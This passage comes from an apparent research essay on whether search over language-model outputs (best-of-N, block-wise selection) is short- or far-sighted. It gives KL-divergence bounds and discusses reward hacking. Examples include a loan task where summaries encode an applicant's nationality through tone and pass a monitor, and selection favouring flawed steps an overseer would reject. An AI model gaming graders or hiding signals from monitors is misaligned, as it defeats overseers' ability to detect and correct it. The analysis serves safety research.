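which is 3.2 nats for n = 64. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route.

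When the search selects after each block, the limits on how much each selection can raise a solution's probability multiply. Ten successive choices among eight candidates can make a solution up to 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely, or 20.8 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that their tighter bound also adds up across blocks.

| Selection | Text generated, in full solutions | Largest increase in a solution's probability | Log of that increase (nats) | Tighter bound on KL (nats) |
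|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 8 | 8 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Best of 64 | 64 | 64 times | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 choices among 8 | 8 | 1.1 billion times | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| 100 choices among 8 | 8 | about 10⁹⁰ times | 208 | 120 |

A search that picks among eight candidate blocks ten times generates an eighth as much text as best-of-64 and can move the output much further from the base model's distribution. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which selects blocks with a learned prefix scorer, reached similar rewards to best-of-N with far fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the bound on KL divergence, summed over selections, for a search with 16-token blocks. The bound rises from 2.9 nats with two candidates per block to 9.4 with four, 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with sixteen, which implies about 15 selections per response.

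The actual divergence can be much lower than these limits. Beirami and colleagues show with a two-outcome example that if a step is equally likely to be right or wrong, even a perfect choice among unlimited candidates produces a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, at that step. In the earlier ten-step problem, choosing among eight candidates per step raises the success rate from 0.1% to 96% and produces a total divergence of about 6.6 nats.

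### Reasons to call it short-sighted

A search can't return a solution that the generator has no chance of writing. A search with few selections also can't make a very rare plan common. A hack that the generator writes once in a million attempts appears in at most 64 of a million best-of-64 searches.

The generator also doesn't learn to adapt its later steps to the search's earlier choices. In the loan task, the ordinary learner's first hack worked just as well when a frozen model made the decisions. It found a better hack only later in training, after the summary and the decision had adapted to each other. A search with a frozen generator can exploit the generator's existing reactions to a summary's tone, but it can't develop a new way for one step to signal another.

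The horizon also ends at the graded answer, so a solution gets no credit for its effect on the next user or on how people will grade future answers. For a mathematics problem, the horizon is only a few pages of text. It grows with the length of the episode, so a business adviser trained on returns a year later would have a horizon of a year.

### Reasons to call it far-sighted

The evaluator looks ahead as far as the graded answer and favours whatever leads to success there. Suppose 5% of the generator's openings are like prefix B, which contains a false line but has a 60% chance of success, and the rest are like prefix A, which is sound but has a 20% chance. A success predictor keeps a B whenever one turns up, which happens 34% of the time with eight candidates and 96% of the time with 64. An overseer who read the steps would reject every B. Raising the share of B from 5% to 96% requires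 a KL divergence of only 2.7 nats from the generator, well within the limit for best-of-64.

The size of the shift is therefore a poor measure of risk. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about training methods that penalise KL divergence from a safe starting model, since the divergence isn't directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. A shift of a few nats can harmlessly improve the algebra or produce a misleading summary. Over-optimisation adds to the problem, because harder selection also favours steps that the evaluator wrongly expects to succeed.

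The limits also rule out almost nothing for long outputs, since a search that makes 100 choices among eight has a bound of 208 nats. They apply only to one search with a fixed generator, but many systems fine-tune the generator on the solutions the search found and then search again, which Uesato and colleagues call expert iteration and treat as reinforcement learning. If the generator copied the selected solutions perfectly, five rounds of best-of-64 could raise a solution's probability by a factor of 64⁵, the same as ten choices among eight. The frozen-generator argument no longer applies either, since each round can adapt the later steps to the earlier ones.

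This kind of foresight is also why people want success predictors. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably never find such a move, because its overseers would not have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they expect developers can detect most hacks. The rules of Go define winning exactly, and a proof checker does the same for formal mathematics, so a surprising route to success in either is a good one. The concern applies to tasks where the grader can be wrong.

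For those tasks, a human filter in front of the predictor, as in Ought's intermediate design, protects only partly. It would remove prefix B, whose error is visible in the text. But the loan summaries had already passed a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, and each read like an ordinary assessment of someone's finances. If eight such summaries passed the filter, a predictor trained on the rewarded decisions would still pick the one whose tone best revealed the applicant's nationality.
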